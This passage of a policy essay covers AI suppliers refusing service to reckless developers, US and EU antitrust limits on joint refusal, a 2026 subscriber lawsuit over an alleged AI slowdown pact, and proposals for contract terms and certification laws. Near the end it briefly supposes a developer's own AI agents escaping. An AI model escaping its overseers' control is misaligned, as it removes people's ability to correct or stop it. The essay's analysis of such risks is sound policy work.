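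More players make restraint harder. If you faced four rivals who chose independently, and any one could spoil the result by rushing, each would have to be 82% likely to hold back. Carlsmith also concedes that some players may not believe in the danger. They would rush whatever the others did and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down. Reassurance wouldn't change their minds, but a chip supplier might still be able to stop them.

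The same reasoning applies among suppliers that have competitors. Each of three memory makers might be willing to refuse a reckless developer if the other two did, but unwilling to go first. Each one's refusal would then be futile only because all three believe it would be. A sole supplier such as ASML doesn't have this excuse, because its refusal doesn't depend on competitors joining in. The memory makers could solve their problem by talking to each other, but doing so might be illegal.

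### The law of joint refusal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone is mostly free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in 1919. If competitors agree not to deal with someone, lawyers call it a group boycott.

Courts treat some such agreements as illegal per se, without asking about their purpose or actual effects. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. In 1959 the Supreme Court condemned an alleged boycott of a single appliance shop in San Francisco, although the shop was too small for its loss to matter much to the market. In 1985 it narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, mainly to those by companies that have market power or control something their targets need to compete. A blocking set comes close to fitting that description,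 so the suppliers whose joint refusal would work best would also be in the most legal danger.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the cheapest engineer might design a dangerous building. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unsafe. In 1941 it had ruled against dress designers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, holding that they could not police the copying themselves, even if it was unlawful. Chip makers who jointly cut off a developer for breaking safety rules would be in much the same position as the designers.

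Antitrust concerns extend to cooperation well short of a boycott. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. CEI, a free-market think tank, cites antitrust experts who thought that even the coalition of companies that received Mythos from Anthropic for defensive security work might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

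Competitors still have several options. They may jointly ask the government for a law, as the staff petition of July 2026 did, or obey a government order. Each may also decide independently to do what the others are doing, because similar behaviour without an agreement is generally legal. Grace points out that societies coordinate this way all the time. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd, and this required no treaty. A norm against supplying untested models could spread in the same way, though norms take time to form and a developer's money works against them.

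### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

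Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies on behalf of every American subscriber. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. Almost all the evidence comes from executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies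 knew they were taking a legal risk.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But under the asymmetry claim, a company that slows down alone can be expected to fall behind.

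The case looks difficult for the plaintiffs. They have to prove an agreement, and several executives may have publicly supported the same idea without agreeing to act on it. They would also have to show that a slowdown cost subscribers something, even though models have kept improving quickly. The companies could probably afford to lose. If 20 million subscribers paid $240 a year each, and a jury decided that slower progress had cut the value of their subscriptions by 5%, the loss would be $240 million a year. Antitrust damages are three times the loss, or $720 million, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

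The plaintiffs also want a court order against the alleged agreement, which would matter more. The lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. In a stag hunt, each side has to convince the other that it will hold back. Amodei and Altman tried to do that in public, and the plaintiffs' lawyers used their statements as evidence. That gives other chief executives a reason not to ask whether a safety agreement is legal.

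### Whether developers need an exemption

The companies have found little official sympathy. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two federal antitrust agencies), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators. Some senators did try to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Exemptions are no easier to get in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and since then its only lenient guidance on standards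 agreed between competitors has covered sustainability (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Critics outside government are suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. An agreement to slow down would suit the leading companies, because they would not have to spend as fast to stay ahead.

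In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most of them opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that antitrust officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third thought Congress should regulate frontier models directly instead. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, but the answers don't simply repeat what the largest AI companies want.

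The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department would challenge a particular plan. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, which gives them an opportunity to do so. Neither a letter nor guidelines would prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', though a judge might take either into account. Miller, who practises antitrust law, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

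Antitrust law probably explains little of what suppliers have done so far. It doesn't stop ASML, a cloud provider or a bank from refusing alone, and there is no sign that suppliers wanted to refuse together but dropped the idea on legal advice. It is a bigger obstacle for developers, some of whom say they would slow down together, though it isn't their only one. Hoffman (2026) notes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of a joint slowdown, and an antitrust waiver would not change his mind.

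### Would it be wise to use these powers for safety?

Even if a chip maker or cloud provider became willing to refuse supplies, it could easily make things worse by stopping the wrong developer. A careful company is more likely to listen to a supplier's concerns and to report its own failures, so it may be the first to lose its supplies. In June 2026 only Anthropic's models went off the market, though Anthropic said other public models were just as capable of the attack that worried officials.

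Carlsmith's numbers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the more careful side will finish first if nobody interferes, which puts the risk of extinction at 50%. If a supplier stops that side and the rival races on and wins, the risk rises to 60%. If the rival holds back too, the risk falls to 10%. Refusing to supply the careful side therefore lowers the overall risk if the rival is more than 20% likely to hold back. A shared supplier such as TSMC, which could refuse both sides, has a much better chance of making the rival hold back than a single town or lender does.

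The power to decide who may build AI is also dangerous. Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI, but one of his main worries is that many international versions would concentrate power in whoever ran them. Chips have many harmless uses, so a government that controlled them tightly enough to prevent forbidden training would also control much ordinary business and research. The Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors shows that officials can use such powers against a developer's safety limits.

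It is also unclear who has the right to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Suppliers have no better claim to decide. Nobody elected the managers of ASML, and a decision by them to halt AI could delay new medicines for billions of people who were never consulted. Developers are also unelected, and they are imposing a risk on the same people. This lack of a mandate is a reason for governments to decide, and it counts as much against developers building AI as against suppliers refusing to help them.

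Leaving these powers unused also carries risks. Carlsmith argues that people who oppose restraint, while admitting that humanity's survival might realistically depend on slowing down, are in effect planning for humanity to die in those cases. He wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI if the evidence of danger grows, even if they don't need to yet. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well.

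Developers have so far volunteered much less. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days, far less than a year or two.

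Using these powers to set conditions seems wiser than using them to stop AI outright. A cloud provider could write the same terms into every large contract, requiring an independent evaluation before a training run above a certain size and a pause if the developer's own agents escape. It would announce the terms in advance, apply them to its own models, and let outside evaluators judge the danger. That would partly answer the objection about mandates, and the provider would face much less antitrust risk if it wrote the terms without consulting its competitors. It would also have better information than past suppliers had, because outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. A developer that disliked the terms could still go elsewhere, so the first provider to adopt them would lose some business unless others followed.

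Governments can avoid that problem by applying one rule to everyone. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements. He suggests making it illegal for a developer to go ahead unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, much as regulators already require for aircraft and nuclear plants. Such a law would also protect companies from charges of conspiring to slow down. It would need published criteria and a way to appeal, both of which critics said were missing when officials held up new models in June 2026.
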